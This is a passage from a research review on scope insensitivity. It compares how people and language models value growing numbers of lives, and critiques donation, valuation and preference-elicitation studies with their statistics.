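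Awad and colleagues found that, among nine base models, those with less compressed number lines were better at comparing numbers, as measured by the probabilities they assigned to the possible answers. This might be because compression makes large numbers harder to tell apart. But the less compressed models had also trained on text in which large numbers were relatively more common, which could have improved their comparisons independently. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change one model's compression without changing what else it has learned.

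### Written reasoning and calculators

Written reasoning can make a comparison easier by putting both quantities in the same format. A model that first rewrites 5.7 × 10² as 570 only has to compare 570 with 580, and the models that Yuchi and colleagues tested made no mistakes when both numerals were in the same notation. Converting 1.2 m to 120 cm removes the conflict between numeral and unit. The model still has to read the numerals it has written, perhaps with the same magnitude direction, but errors from mixed formats should largely disappear.

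Reasoning step by step can reverse the human distance effect, in which people compare items more accurately when they are further apart. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) tested 22 language models on ordered items. For orders the models had learned in training, they were more accurate on items six places apart than on neighbours in 82 of 110 cases. When the models had to work out the order from the prompt, 15 of the 22 did worse on the more distant items. Of the 17 models for which the study could compare reasoning needs, 15 needed more written reasoning for the distant items. Inferring the order of items six places apart takes more steps, whereas an approximate scale should make them easier to compare. These items were not numbers, but the result suggests that the difficulty of a comparison depends on how the model makes it.

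*Number Understanding of LLMs* reports that chain-of-thought methods, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, were hard to scale up for basic number tasks, though that finding predates the models of 2026. A calculator avoids these steps and gives an exact result if the model enters the right numbers. Exact arithmetic, whether written out or done with a calculator, can keep a model from relying on an approximate scale to judge which quantity is larger or by what factor. The model must still decide how much that factor should matter in its choice.

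None of these patching experiments examined a model while it was reasoning in writing. Sasaki and colleagues explain that this would be difficult because the information needed for the comparison may be spread over many generated tokens. Most of the models in these experiments have 7 or 8 billion parameters and answer immediately, so they are a poor guide to how the leading models of 2026 encode magnitudes when they reason at length.

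## How people value growing numbers of lives

When researchers ask people how much it is worth to save 2,000 or 200,000 lives, the answers often barely differ, and sometimes people value the larger group less. This happens even though educated adults know which number is larger. Some of these findings have replicated poorly, and only a few studies connect them to how people perceive numbers.

### Birds, refugees and sick children

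After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon funded research on whether surveys can put a price on environmental damage. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked visitors to two Atlanta-area malls what they would pay to cover waste-oil ponds in which migrating waterfowl die. One group read that the covers would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, a second group read 20,000, and a third read 200,000. Each group had just over 280 people. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively, and the median was $25 in all three groups.

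The answers varied widely, so the averages are imprecise. By a rough calculation, the true average for 200,000 birds could be nearly 50% higher than for 2,000. Even then, it would be far below a proportional response, which would have been about $8,000.

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues kept the number of lives saved constant and varied how many people were in danger. In their first study, 54 students compared aid programmes, two of which would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera. One served a camp of 11,000 people and the other a camp of 250,000. Students rated the programme for the smaller camp more favourably. When asked directly, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% favoured the larger one.

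In a second study, students judged whether to send a smaller or a larger camp a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 patients alive. They rated the plane's benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for the smaller camp and 4.54 for the larger. They were willing to send it to the smaller camp in 93% of cases and to the larger in 59%. These figures exclude the 17% of students who thought the plane would save more people in the smaller camp.

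In *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) asked people to donate toward treating either one sick child or a group of eight, with the same total sum needed in both cases. People gave considerably more to the single child when the appeal identified the child, for example with a picture, but identifying the eight children made essentially no difference.

Västfjäll and colleagues tested whether people already give less when the number of children rises from one to two. The table shows average gifts in Swedish kronor.

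| Experiment | One child | Two children | Eight children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical gifts, 208 students | 37.7 | 26.3 | Not tested |
| Real gifts, 168 students | 24.5 | 21.5 | Not tested |
| Real gifts, 107 students who saw all group sizes | 24.9 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Hypothetical gifts, 131 students, unrelated children | 31.8 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| Same experiment, children from one family | Not applicable | 32.9 | 32.1 |

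In every experiment with unrelated children, people give less as the group grows, but the drop is small when the money is real. In the experiment with 168 students, the difference of 3 kronor is statistically significant only on a one-sided test. Among the students who saw all three group sizes, the group of eight children received 14% less than the single child.

### Replications and contrary findings

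The drop in giving from one victim to eight has not replicated reliably. A preregistered replication of one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments, with 1,835 American participants, found no significant difference in giving between one child and eight, whether or not the appeal identified them. Participants could pledge at most $5 of imaginary money, and the average pledge was about $3, so the limit may have hidden differences. *The elusive power of the individual victim* also found no effect of the number of victims on feelings or on willingness to volunteer.

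These results count against compassion fade, but a flat value curve is still scope-insensitive.

The identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to a named or pictured person than to anonymous ones, is also disputed. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis of 41 results estimated the effect at about a tenth of a standard deviation (d = 0.10), and one of the largest experiments, with 12,802 participants, found almost no effect. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same studies, adjusting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and estimated an effect close to zero.

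They also tried to repeat an experiment from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), in which people gave more to an identified victim than to victims described by statistics. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in an entry also titled *Sympathy and callousness*, lists the attempt as failed, with an estimated effect of zero. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) likewise found that identifying a child could strengthen people's feelings without raising their donations. In its experiment on childhood cancer, people gave less after reading a letter about a named girl than after reading a general description of a hospital's work ($56 compared with $71).

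This effect is weak, but that is little evidence about how value grows with numbers, because an experiment can test the effect by comparing one named child with one anonymous child, without changing the number of victims. The bird survey, by contrast, changed the number of birds without identifying any of them.

Economists also disputed the bird survey. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) advised the US government on using such surveys in claims for environmental damage. According to Desvousges, the panel required a survey to pass a scope test, in which separate groups of respondents must give higher values for greater damage. The economist Richard Carson reviewed such tests in 1997 and found that most surveys passed.

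However, a survey can pass a scope test even if people's offers rise much more slowly than the number of lives. If people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds and $120 to save 200,000, a large enough sample would show a significant difference, although the number of birds had grown a hundredfold and the offer by only half. Carson's review is good evidence that the result of the actual bird study is not typical, but it does not show that people value lives in proportion to their number.

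### Why the value curve might flatten

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for these results, and more than one could be true (Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues, 2013, *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*). The table compares the predictions of four of these explanations with those of a compressed number scale.

| Explanation | More lives, each option judged alone | More lives, options side by side | Same number saved, more people in danger |
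|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling does not grow with numbers | Flat or falling | Rises if people calculate instead | No clear prediction |
| Numbers are hard to evaluate alone | Nearly flat | Rises | No change |
| People care about the proportion saved | Depends on the proportion | Depends on the proportion | Falls |
| The payment question limits the answer | Flat near the limit | Flat near the limit | No change |
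| People compress numbers | Rises but flattens | Rises but flattens | Falls if people judge the total death toll |

#### Feeling

Västfjäll and colleagues argue that compassion depends on attention to an individual, and that people cannot feel eight times as much compassion for eight children. They recorded activity in the muscle people use to smile, as a sign of positive feeling. The activity was strongest when participants looked at one child and much weaker for two or eight. This drop statistically accounted for the drop in donations.

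Their best evidence is the experiment with families. Describing eight children as one family, and showing them in one photograph, raised the average gift from 20 to 32 kronor. Both appeals involved eight children, so compressed numbers cannot explain the difference. But each group had only about 26 people, and describing the children as a family also made them seem more in need.

The evidence that feeling causes the fall in giving is weaker, because the researchers measured feelings but did not change them independently. In the experiment with 168 students, participants rated their feelings after donating, so the size of the gift could have influenced the rating. Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016) propose in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* that the number of victims and their identifiability affect donations through different mechanisms, some involving feeling and others thought.

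Västfjäll and colleagues also asked 559 students to choose between two plans for a chemical leak. Plan A had even odds of 40 or 60 deaths, and Plan B had even odds of 150 deaths or none. About half chose B. When B's better outcome was the death of one named engineer instead of no deaths, 34% chose it, although the expected number of deaths rose only from 75 to 75.5.

The researchers attribute the shift to feelings about the engineer. But the change also removed the chance that nobody would die, which had attracted many students to B. No group saw a version with one anonymous death, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

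#### Numbers without a comparison

A person who reads about 2,000 birds, with no other number for comparison, may not know whether 2,000 is many. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) describes an experiment by Christopher Hsee and colleagues in which people who considered a single project offered no more to save 200 polar bears than others offered to save 100. People who saw both projects offered almost twice as much for 200 as for 100.

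This result is difficult to explain with a fixed compressed scale for numbers, because both groups read the same numerals and the compression should have flattened the answers in both. However, the experiment involved only a doubling, and people may still compress much larger differences when they see the options together.

Comparing options can also reverse people's preferences. Erlandsson recounts that in later experiments by Kogut and Ritov, people gave more to one identified child than to a group when they judged each appeal alone. People gave equal amounts to each when they saw both appeals, and more people chose the group when they had to pick one.

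Moche and colleagues provided a comparison in another way, by asking some participants how much they would give to buy Christmas presents for one poor child, or for five, before asking about a whole kindergarten. The table shows the average hypothetical gifts.

| Question | 20 children | 200 children | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole group only | $39 | $75 | 1.9 |
| One or five children first, then the whole group | $63 | $204 | 3.2 |

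Gifts for 20 and 200 children differed by a statistically significant amount only among people who had first considered a smaller number. Their gifts rose roughly with the square root of the number of children, which is far less than proportionally. The average of $204 is uncertain because a few people named very large sums.

#### The proportion saved

The results of the camp experiments are consistent with people caring about the proportion of lives saved, since 4,500 people are 41% of the smaller camp but only 2% of the larger. Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that proportions are also the most important cause of the identifiable victim effect. For example, a girl trapped in a well is the only person in danger, so rescuing her saves 100% of the people at risk.

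A compressed scale for death tolls makes a similar prediction, but it also predicts that the last lives saved in a disaster should seem much more valuable than the first. On a logarithmic scale, reducing deaths from 2,000 to 1,000 is about 68 times as large a step as reducing them from 99,000 to 98,000.

The study with the water-purifying plane allows a rough test of this prediction. In the larger camp, the plane raised the share of patients' water needs met from 5% to 7% (early aid) or from 93% to 95% (late aid). On a logarithmic scale of unmet need, the late increase is about 16 times as large as the early one. Yet across both camps, students rated late aid only slightly higher than early aid (5.73 versus 5.27), and the difference in ratings between the camps was four times as large. The ratings fit a concern for the proportion saved better than they fit a logarithmic scale of unmet need,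 although ratings capped at 8 cannot show a sixteenfold difference.

Another experiment by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues shows that the weight people give to the proportion of lives saved depends heavily on the task. They asked 165 students how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. For 65% of the students, the answer rose with the disease's death toll. The median student in this group required 9,000 lives saved for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. But when the same students ranked three treatments and could see how many lives each would save, only 16% consistently favoured the one that would save the largest proportion of a disease's victims.

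People who care more about a cause may rely less on proportions. Markowitz and colleagues told students about 450 breeding platforms for wood storks in a population of either 1,100 or 25,000 birds. Students who did not consider themselves environmentalists offered $14 when the population was smaller and $9 when it was larger, while environmentalists offered $18 and $19.

#### The payment question

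Someone who values every life equally and gives $80 to save 2,000 birds may not be able to afford $8,000 to save 200,000. Donation experiments often limit donations to much smaller amounts, such as the 70 kronor that Västfjäll and colleagues gave their participants. People may also give the same customary amount to any good cause. Donations that stay flat as the number of lives grows therefore do not show that donors consider the additional lives worthless.

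How much people say they would pay also depends heavily on how a survey asks. In a second survey by Desvousges and colleagues, about protection from oil spills, 34% of people agreed to pay $1,000 when the question named that sum, but only 3% offered at least that much when they had to name a sum themselves. People were not willing to pay more to prevent the effects of all spills than those of small spills alone, whichever way the question was asked.

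Limits on what people can pay could explain why donations stay flat as the number of lives grows, but not why people would give less for eight children than for one. They also do not explain the camp experiments, in which the students were not spending their own money.

### Number perception and choices about money

The closest human evidence linking compressed numbers to compressed valuations comes mainly from studies of money. In 2014, Dan Schley and Ellen Peters compared how people placed numerals on a line with how they valued sums of money. People whose placements were more curved also tended to have more curved valuations. The placements also statistically explained part of the relationship between people's number skills and their risky choices.

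This evidence is correlational, so people with weaker number skills might do worse on both tasks for some other reason, such as less attention or education. Number-line placements are also an uncertain measure of mental compression.

Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford (2021) set out a mechanism by which noisy number perception could make people avoid risk. In their model, a person represents a sum of money, X, on a logarithmic scale with some noise. The person also knows roughly which sums are likely, and combines that knowledge with the noisy impression to make the best possible guess. This pulls the guess towards a typical sum, so very large sums seem smaller than they are. The typical guess follows a power law:

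guess = c × X^β, with β = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

Here c is a constant, σ² is the usual variance of the logarithms of the sums, and ν² is the variance of the noise. Noise makes β less than 1, which flattens the curve.

Now suppose the person can take a sum C for certain or accept a probability p of winning X. The model predicts that they will usually take the gamble if

X / C > (1 / p)^(1/β)

Khaw and colleagues used a gamble with a 58% chance of winning. Someone who represents the amounts without noise should accept it if the prize is more than 1.72 times the certain sum. If the noise variance is a quarter of σ², then β is 0.8, and the prize has to be almost twice the certain sum before the person accepts. The person avoids risk even though they want to win as much money as possible on average.

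The logarithmic scale flattens the valuation only when there is noise. If ν² is zero, a person can undo the logarithm exactly, so β is 1 and the guess equals the true sum. With noise, the person loses some information about the sum and relies partly on what is typical instead, which flattens the valuation.

The same formula can be applied to lives, although Khaw and colleagues tested it only with money. If β is 0.8, a person choosing between saving 1,000 people for certain and a chance of saving 100,000 would require at least a 2.5% chance, while someone without noise would require 1%. The threshold would rise to 10%, as with a square-root curve, if the noise variance equaled σ².

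Khaw and colleagues found that the model described people's choices well. But they inferred the noise from those same choices and did not measure or change number perception separately, so their experiment shows that noisy perception could explain risk aversion over small sums but does not establish that it does.

Miguel Barretto-García and colleagues (2023) filled part of this gap by measuring number perception in a separate task and using brain scans to estimate how precisely each person's parietal cortex represented magnitude. People with more precise representations were less averse to financial risk and made more consistent choices. This is better evidence than a model fitted only to choices, but it is still correlational and about money. To test the cause directly, researchers would have to make the same person's number perception more or less precise and see whether their risk aversion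 changed.

### Death tolls and how people remember them

One study suggests that people do not have a single fixed scale for lives. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe the study, in which Craig Summers and others asked people to judge the size of wars by the number of deaths. The judgements followed Stevens' power law with an exponent of 0.32, so a war with nine times as many deaths would seem only about twice as large. When the researchers presented the same casualties as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, which is almost linear.

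The researchers changed the presentation and the judgements changed, so this is causal evidence about how people judge losses of life. But people judged how large a loss seems, not what they would sacrifice to prevent it. The result is also evidence against a fixed power scale for all numbers, since such a scale would compress the daily figures too.

Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara proposed in 2009 that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they remember. In the simplest version of this account, the severity of n deaths is its rank:

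severity of n deaths = share of remembered events with fewer than n deaths

Suppose a person remembers 100 deadly events, of which 70 killed fewer than 10 people, 20 killed between 10 and 99, 8 killed between 100 and 999, and 2 killed more. An event with 10 deaths ranks above 70 of them, one with 100 above 90, and one with 1,000 above 98. If the person judges severity by this rank, the step from 10 to 100 deaths adds 20 points of severity, and the step from 100 to 1,000 adds only 8. A logarithmic scale would make the two steps equal, so this person's valuation flattens faster than a logarithm.

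Olivola explains in a summary for the British Academy that most deadly events kill few people, which should make people more sensitive to differences between small death tolls than between large ones. This explanation resembles the efficient-coding rule for number scales, but it uses the frequency of death tolls instead of the frequency of numbers.

This account also predicts that people will take risks to avoid deaths. If 20 deaths seem less than twice as bad as 10, a 50% chance of 20 deaths seems better than 10 deaths for certain, although the average number of deaths is the same. Olivola and Sagara varied the death tolls that participants saw before choosing between such options, and participants' willingness to take risks changed as predicted.

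People were also less risk-seeking in countries where they more often hear about events with many deaths. This comparison is correlational, because countries differ in many other ways. The experiment is causal and concerns lives, so it is the most relevant human test for moral choices. However, it changed the death tolls that people had available for comparison, and did not show that this altered how they perceived the numbers themselves.

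## How much models give as the number of victims grows

Language models tend to give less when a charity appeal describes three million hungry children instead of one. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) reports this result from one of its ten experiments, which together covered 16 models from nine developers and 51,955 trials. Most of the ten adapt human studies of the identifiable victim effect, and only two were designed to vary the number of victims.

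The prompt in the victim-count experiment told the model that it had just earned $5 for completing a survey and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. It then described 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 3,000,000 hungry children in Mali. The model picked a gift in whole dollars from $0 to $5. A separate instruction told it to answer "as a person would". One version of each appeal stated only the number, and another added a comparison (for example, 100,000 children would fill a large football stadium).

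Over 2,492 trials, the average gift fell 28%, from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million. The added comparisons raised gifts slightly for the two largest groups but did not remove the decline. A logarithmic fit, in which each tenfold increase in the number of children changes the gift by the same amount, explained 6% of the variation in gifts. A linear fit, in which each additional child changes the gift by the same amount, explained 2%. Both figures are low partly because some models give more than others regardless of the number of children.

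The models also differed in how they responded to the number of children, which explained 33% of the variation in gifts from Meta's Llama 3 70B but none of the variation in gifts from IBM's Granite or Alibaba's Qwen3-235B.

### A falling curve

Raiyan interprets the decline as psychophysical numbing and takes the better logarithmic fit as confirmation. But that term describes a value curve that rises and flattens. A line through the two reported averages has a minus sign:

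gift = $3.29 − $0.14 × log₁₀ N

The total gift falls by 14 cents with every tenfold increase in N, the number of children. This decline is compassion fade, which a compressed number scale cannot produce on its own.

The reported statistics do not quite match this line. If gifts fell steadily along it, with equal numbers of trials at each level, the logarithmic fit should explain about 10% of the variation, but the reported figure is 6%. The decline may be less regular than the line, or smaller than the two averages imply.

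Part of the drop may also come from how the appeals describe the children. The appeal for one child gives her name, Amara, and her age, six, while the appeals for larger groups mention only "children", so going from one child to ten changes the description as well as the number. In another of the experiments, stating the age of an otherwise anonymous child raised the average gift by 38 cents, but adding the child's sex, name and home town lowered it again.

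### One child or eight

The second experiment on number gives a cleaner comparison. It used appeals for one child or eight children who needed medical treatment. Some appeals described the children in detail, and others left them anonymous. The table shows this comparison alongside the others. The experiments used different prompts, so only the two gifts within a row can be compared.

| Appeals compared | First gift | Second gift | What differs |
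|---|---|---|---|
| One named child, three million children | $3.29 | $2.38 | Number and description |
| One anonymous child, eight anonymous children | $3.33 | $3.13 | Number |
| One fully described child, eight fully described children | $3.598 | $3.594 | Number and length of the text |
| One named child, statistics about millions | $4.06 | $3.79 | Mainly description, but also number |

The appeals for anonymous children provide the best evidence about the effect of number alone, because the one-child and eight-child versions have almost the same wording. The models gave 20 cents (6%) less to eight children than to one. This drop is small, and it comes from repeated answers by the same 16 models.

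Raiyan calls the nearly identical gifts for fully described children "perfect quantity neglect". But the appeal for eight children is much longer, because it includes eight short biographies. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that just lengthening the description of a harbour view nearly doubled the price Gemini 3.1 Pro would pay for it, and more than quadrupled the price for two other models. The extra text could therefore have offset a fall in giving as the number of children grew.

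In Kogut and Ritov's original experiment, treating one child cost the same total as treating eight, so a gift towards the eight did more good. The prompts for models also leave out this total. If treating eight children costs eight times as much as treating one, $5 pays for the same amount of treatment in both cases, and equal gifts are reasonable.

Detailed descriptions raised gifts for groups at least as much as for single children, unlike in Kogut and Ritov's study. The models' ratings of their own distress statistically accounted for about 27% of the effect of the descriptions. But the required format put the gift before the ratings, so the gift amount could have influenced the ratings.

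### What a $5 gift can measure

Raiyan holds that a rational donor's gifts should rise with the number of victims, ideally in proportion. That is true only if a gift to a larger crisis helps more people. If $5 buys one child a week of meals whether 1,000 or 100,000 children are hungry, a donor who values every child equally could give the same amount in both cases. Giving less to the larger crisis is harder to defend, since the money could feed at least as many children there.

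The decline could also come from a concern for proportions, as in the refugee-camp experiments on people, because $5 meets a smaller share of the need as the crisis grows.

The prompt does not make clear that the money would reach the children it describes. They live in Mali, in West Africa, but the donations are meant to relieve a food crisis in Southern Africa and Ethiopia.

The models could not give in proportion to the number of children, because the smallest gift above zero was $1. A model that gave the full $5 for three million children would have had to give about 17 cents for 100,000.

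The $5 upper limit also hides differences. In the basic experiment on identified victims, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the full $5 every time, and Granite almost always did. Granite's giving may therefore have stayed flat as the number of children grew only because it was already at the limit. The limit is less likely to explain Qwen3's flat giving, because Qwen3 averaged less than $5 in the basic experiment. It also doesn't explain the overall decline, because a limit can hide a rise or a fall but can't cause a fall.

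Dollar amounts in such tasks also depend on the wording. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) had models divide $10,000 among requests for aid. Changing the prompt affected the amounts more than the ranking of the models. Differences between models may therefore be more reliable than a particular average such as $2.38.

The instruction to answer as a person would is another problem, because a model that follows it well should reproduce what it has learned about human donors, including their inconsistencies. Many of the prompts reuse the text of *Sympathy and callousness*, including its seven-year-old girl called Rokia, and when Raiyan asked about the identifiable victim effect, 94.5% of answers described it correctly. The models may therefore have been imitating participants in a familiar experiment.

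Models can answer quite differently without that role. An informal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the ais seem like eas a quick look at two prompts*, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini an open-ended question about where they would give money. All three tended to give answers in line with effective altruism, a movement that compares charities by how much good each dollar does.

### Seeing both appeals at once

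Side-by-side comparison makes people more sensitive to numbers in some studies, so it might do the same for models. Raiyan tested this only with identified victims. When models saw one appeal at a time, they gave $2.94 to Rokia and $2.78 to relieve a food crisis described in statistics. When they saw both together, they divided $5 among Rokia ($2.47 on average), a general fund for the millions affected ($1.28) and themselves ($1.31). These reported averages add up to $5.06, which is too far above $5 for rounding to explain, although Raiyan attributes the difference to rounding.

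When models divided $5 between Rokia and the fund, Rokia's share was almost twice the fund's, whereas her gift was only 6% larger when models saw the appeals separately. This suggests that joint evaluation increases the identifiable victim effect. Raiyan concludes instead that it halves the effect, based on a comparison of the $2.94 given to Rokia alone with an average of $2.85 in the joint condition. But $2.85 is about halfway between the averages for the two separate appeals, so this comparison would halve a gap of any size.

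Models therefore still favoured one named girl even when the prompt also mentioned the millions. The prompt did not state how many people a dollar would help in either case, so it is unclear whether the models gave up any lives by favouring her. Erlandsson separated these possibilities in people by testing each preference twice, once with two equally efficient projects and once with unequal ones. The same design would work for models.

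### Reasoning prompts

The experiment on reasoning also tested the effect of identifying a victim rather than the effect of the number of victims. It compared donations to a named child with donations prompted by statistics, under four different instructions.

| Instruction before answering | Named child | Statistics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | $0.17 |
| Think step by step about the gift's impact | $3.26 | $2.84 | $0.42 |
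| Think about the victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | $0.29 |
| Think about lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −$0.08 |

Telling models to think step by step more than doubled the gap, even though the instruction asked them how many people the money could help and how to use it most effectively. Raiyan suggests that each sentence of reasoning reinforces the emotional tone of the one before, but has not yet checked this against the models' written reasoning. A simpler explanation is that Rokia's appeal promises that a gift will change her life, while the statistical appeal does not mention what a gift would achieve. A model that thinks about impact therefore has more information about it in Rokia's case.

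It is also unclear how much the models reasoned before answering. They were asked to reason first, but the required format put the amount before the explanation. A model that strictly followed the format would have chosen its gift before reasoning about it, unless it reasoned internally first.

Two other attempts to change the models' approach had mixed results. Models gave the named child an average of $2.84 after a set of arithmetic problems and $3.35 after questions about feelings, while their gifts to statistical victims changed little. After reading a short lesson on the identifiable victim effect, they gave the same amount to the named child and 18 cents less to statistical victims. None of these experiments combined a reasoning prompt with the six victim counts, so they do not show whether reasoning would stop gifts from falling as the number of victims rises.

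It is unclear whether models built for reasoning avoid the bias towards a single named victim. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave slightly more in response to statistics than to a named child, which Raiyan attributes to utilitarian reasoning. But GPT-5.2 favoured the named child when it always chose its most likely words, and the statistics when its choice of words was more random. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), a study of shopping choices, found that neither larger models nor more reasoning consistently reduced the influence of irrelevant context.

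### When a larger problem means a larger benefit

A better test of scope sensitivity would let the benefit grow with the number of people. An early test did this with office workers' time rather than lives. The 2023 LessWrong post *does chat gpt display scope insensitivity* asked gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, what share of its revenue a company should spend to solve a problem. Each affected employee lost the equivalent of one working day a week, and the post varied the percentage of the workforce affected.

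The model recommended exactly the same spending whenever more than 25% of employees were affected, even though solving the problem for 50% is worth twice as much as solving it for 25%. Its answers also barely changed when the problem stopped affected employees from working at all, which raises the lost working time from 10% to 50% when half the workforce is affected. Asking the model to state its reasoning did not help, and the reasoning was often poor.

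The author asked each of these questions in a separate conversation. When the author asked them in a single conversation, from the smallest percentage to the largest, the recommended spending rose with the size of the problem. But the earlier answers were then in the model's context, and the order of the questions may have led it to give a higher figure each time. The author calls the test "quick and dirty", and it covers only one model, which is now obsolete.

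Newer models show a similar pattern with money. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to 50. They fitted a power law to the ratings, so the exponents can be read as Stevens exponents. The table gives the approximate exponent ranges for gpt-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, the two models they tested in all three conditions.

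| How the model rated the amounts | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Each in a separate conversation | 0.16 to 0.20 |
| One at a time, with its earlier ratings in view | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| All together in one list | 0.87 to 0.98 |

With an exponent of 0.18, the model rates a win of £12 only about twice as highly as one of £0.20, although it is 60 times as large. With an exponent of 0.9, it rates the larger win about 40 times as highly. The model and the amounts are the same in both cases, so the flat ratings do not reflect a fixed limit on how the model can value money. A model shown one amount at a time has to place it on a scale from −50 to 50 with no information about any larger amounts that may follow. The same difficulty arises when it has to choose a gift between $0 and $5 for 1,000 children.

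The flat ratings did not carry over into choices either. Marks and Vollberg had the models choose between a gamble and a guaranteed amount. Five of the nine chat models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average.

No published donation test seems to vary how many people each gift would help. In the closest later test, reported in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six models a survey that economists had already used with American households. Each model advised a household on whether to vote for a yearly tax, lasting five years, to improve rivers and lakes. The improvement covered the household's local watershed, a distant one of the same size, or a region about 25 times as large that included the local watershed.

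Two older models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, voted for the tax at almost any price, so their answers reveal little about value. The two newest, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every scope test that Alexander and Kling could score, but those tests check only that a larger region is not valued less than a smaller one it contains. For a household with an income of $75,000 and an improvement of one step on a six-step scale, the estimated amounts barely reflect the difference in size between regions.

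| | Local watershed | Distant watershed | Whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 | $462 | $1,463 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 | $925 | $2,066 |
| Households in the original survey | $316 | $165 | $300 |

For Claude Sonnet 5, improving a single distant watershed is worth $462 a year. Extending the improvement from the local watershed to the whole region, which adds an area about 24 times as large as the local watershed, raises the amount by only $308. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the same extension adds $443, about half the value of one distant watershed. The standard errors range from about $50 to $160, so these differences are imprecise, but the increases are far from proportional to the added area. A household's limited income hardly explains why 24 more watersheds add no more than one is worth alone, though it could explain why the total does not grow 25-fold.

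This is the best evidence so far that recent models can be scope-insensitive when the benefit actually grows. But it is weak evidence of how they value lives, because the quantity is an area of water, and an adviser to one household has good reason to care most about the water nearby.

Models respond to the number of lives when a choice sets some lives directly against others. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested four OpenAI models on the trolley dilemma, in which diverting a runaway tram kills one person and saves five. After the study removed confounding features of the prompts, all four models tended to favour saving the five, and the reasoning models answered much like the others. However, a model would favour saving the five even if it valued five lives only slightly more than one.

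## How models trade numbers of lives against other outcomes

Researchers have to offer a model something else in exchange for lives to find out how much more it values five lives than one. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with many kinds of outcome at once and found that value often rose with the logarithm of the number of units. A compressed number scale could produce that curve, but so could a model that values every life equally and makes larger errors when comparing larger numbers.

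### From forced choices to a value curve

Each question described two states of the world, such as one in which the model receives a pet parrot and one in which AI systems gain the legal right to own property. The model had to choose the one it would prefer by answering only "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options, because some models favour a particular letter. Their main experiments covered 500 outcomes and 23 models.

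The answers give a probability for each pair. A model that picks x over y in 16 of 20 answers prefers it with a probability of 80%. To turn these probabilities into values, the researchers used a Thurstonian model, which assumes that the value of an outcome varies from answer to answer around an average:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)]

Here μ is the average value of an outcome and σ² is the variance of its noise. The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, converts the result into a probability, turning 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. A program then searches for the averages and variances that best reproduce all the choices. Asking about every pair would take too many questions, so the program concentrates on pairs whose values seem close and whose outcomes it has rarely compared.

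This scheme fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Probes could also predict the fitted values from the hidden states of larger models, but this does not show that the models use this information to choose.

For numbers of lives, each outcome had the form "N units of X", where X might be people from a certain country. In a second step, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to the values for each X:

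U(N) = a × ln N + b

The constant b is the value of one unit, and a is the slope. Every doubling adds the same amount, 0.69 × a, whether the number goes from 1 to 2 or from 500 to 1,000.

They describe the fit as often very good, but the example in their appendix shows GPT-4o's values for amounts of wellbeing, not numbers of lives. They dropped any good for which the mean squared error exceeded 0.05, which allows a typical error of about 0.22 on fitted values that run from about −3 to 3. This is a weak test of the curve's shape, because a horizontal line would also pass if the values for three quantities rose by only 0.5 in total, in even steps.

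### An exchange rate that changes with the number

An exchange rate comes from setting two fitted curves equal. Suppose N units of one good are worth as much as M units of another:

a₁ × ln N + b₁ = a₂ × ln M + b₂

Solving for M gives

M = e^[(b₁ − b₂) / a₂] × N^(a₁ / a₂)

If the slopes are equal, the exponent on N is 1 and the exchange rate is the same at every number. Otherwise, the exchange rate changes with N. The table shows two goods with the same b, where the first has a slope of 1 and the second 0.8.

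| Units of the first good | Equivalent units of the second | Second per unit of the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 18 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 316 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 5,623 | 5.6 |

A model with these curves values one person in each group equally, but would let 5,000 people in the second group die to save 1,000 in the first. A single exchange rate cannot capture this, because the rate changes with the number of people unless the two curves have the same slope.

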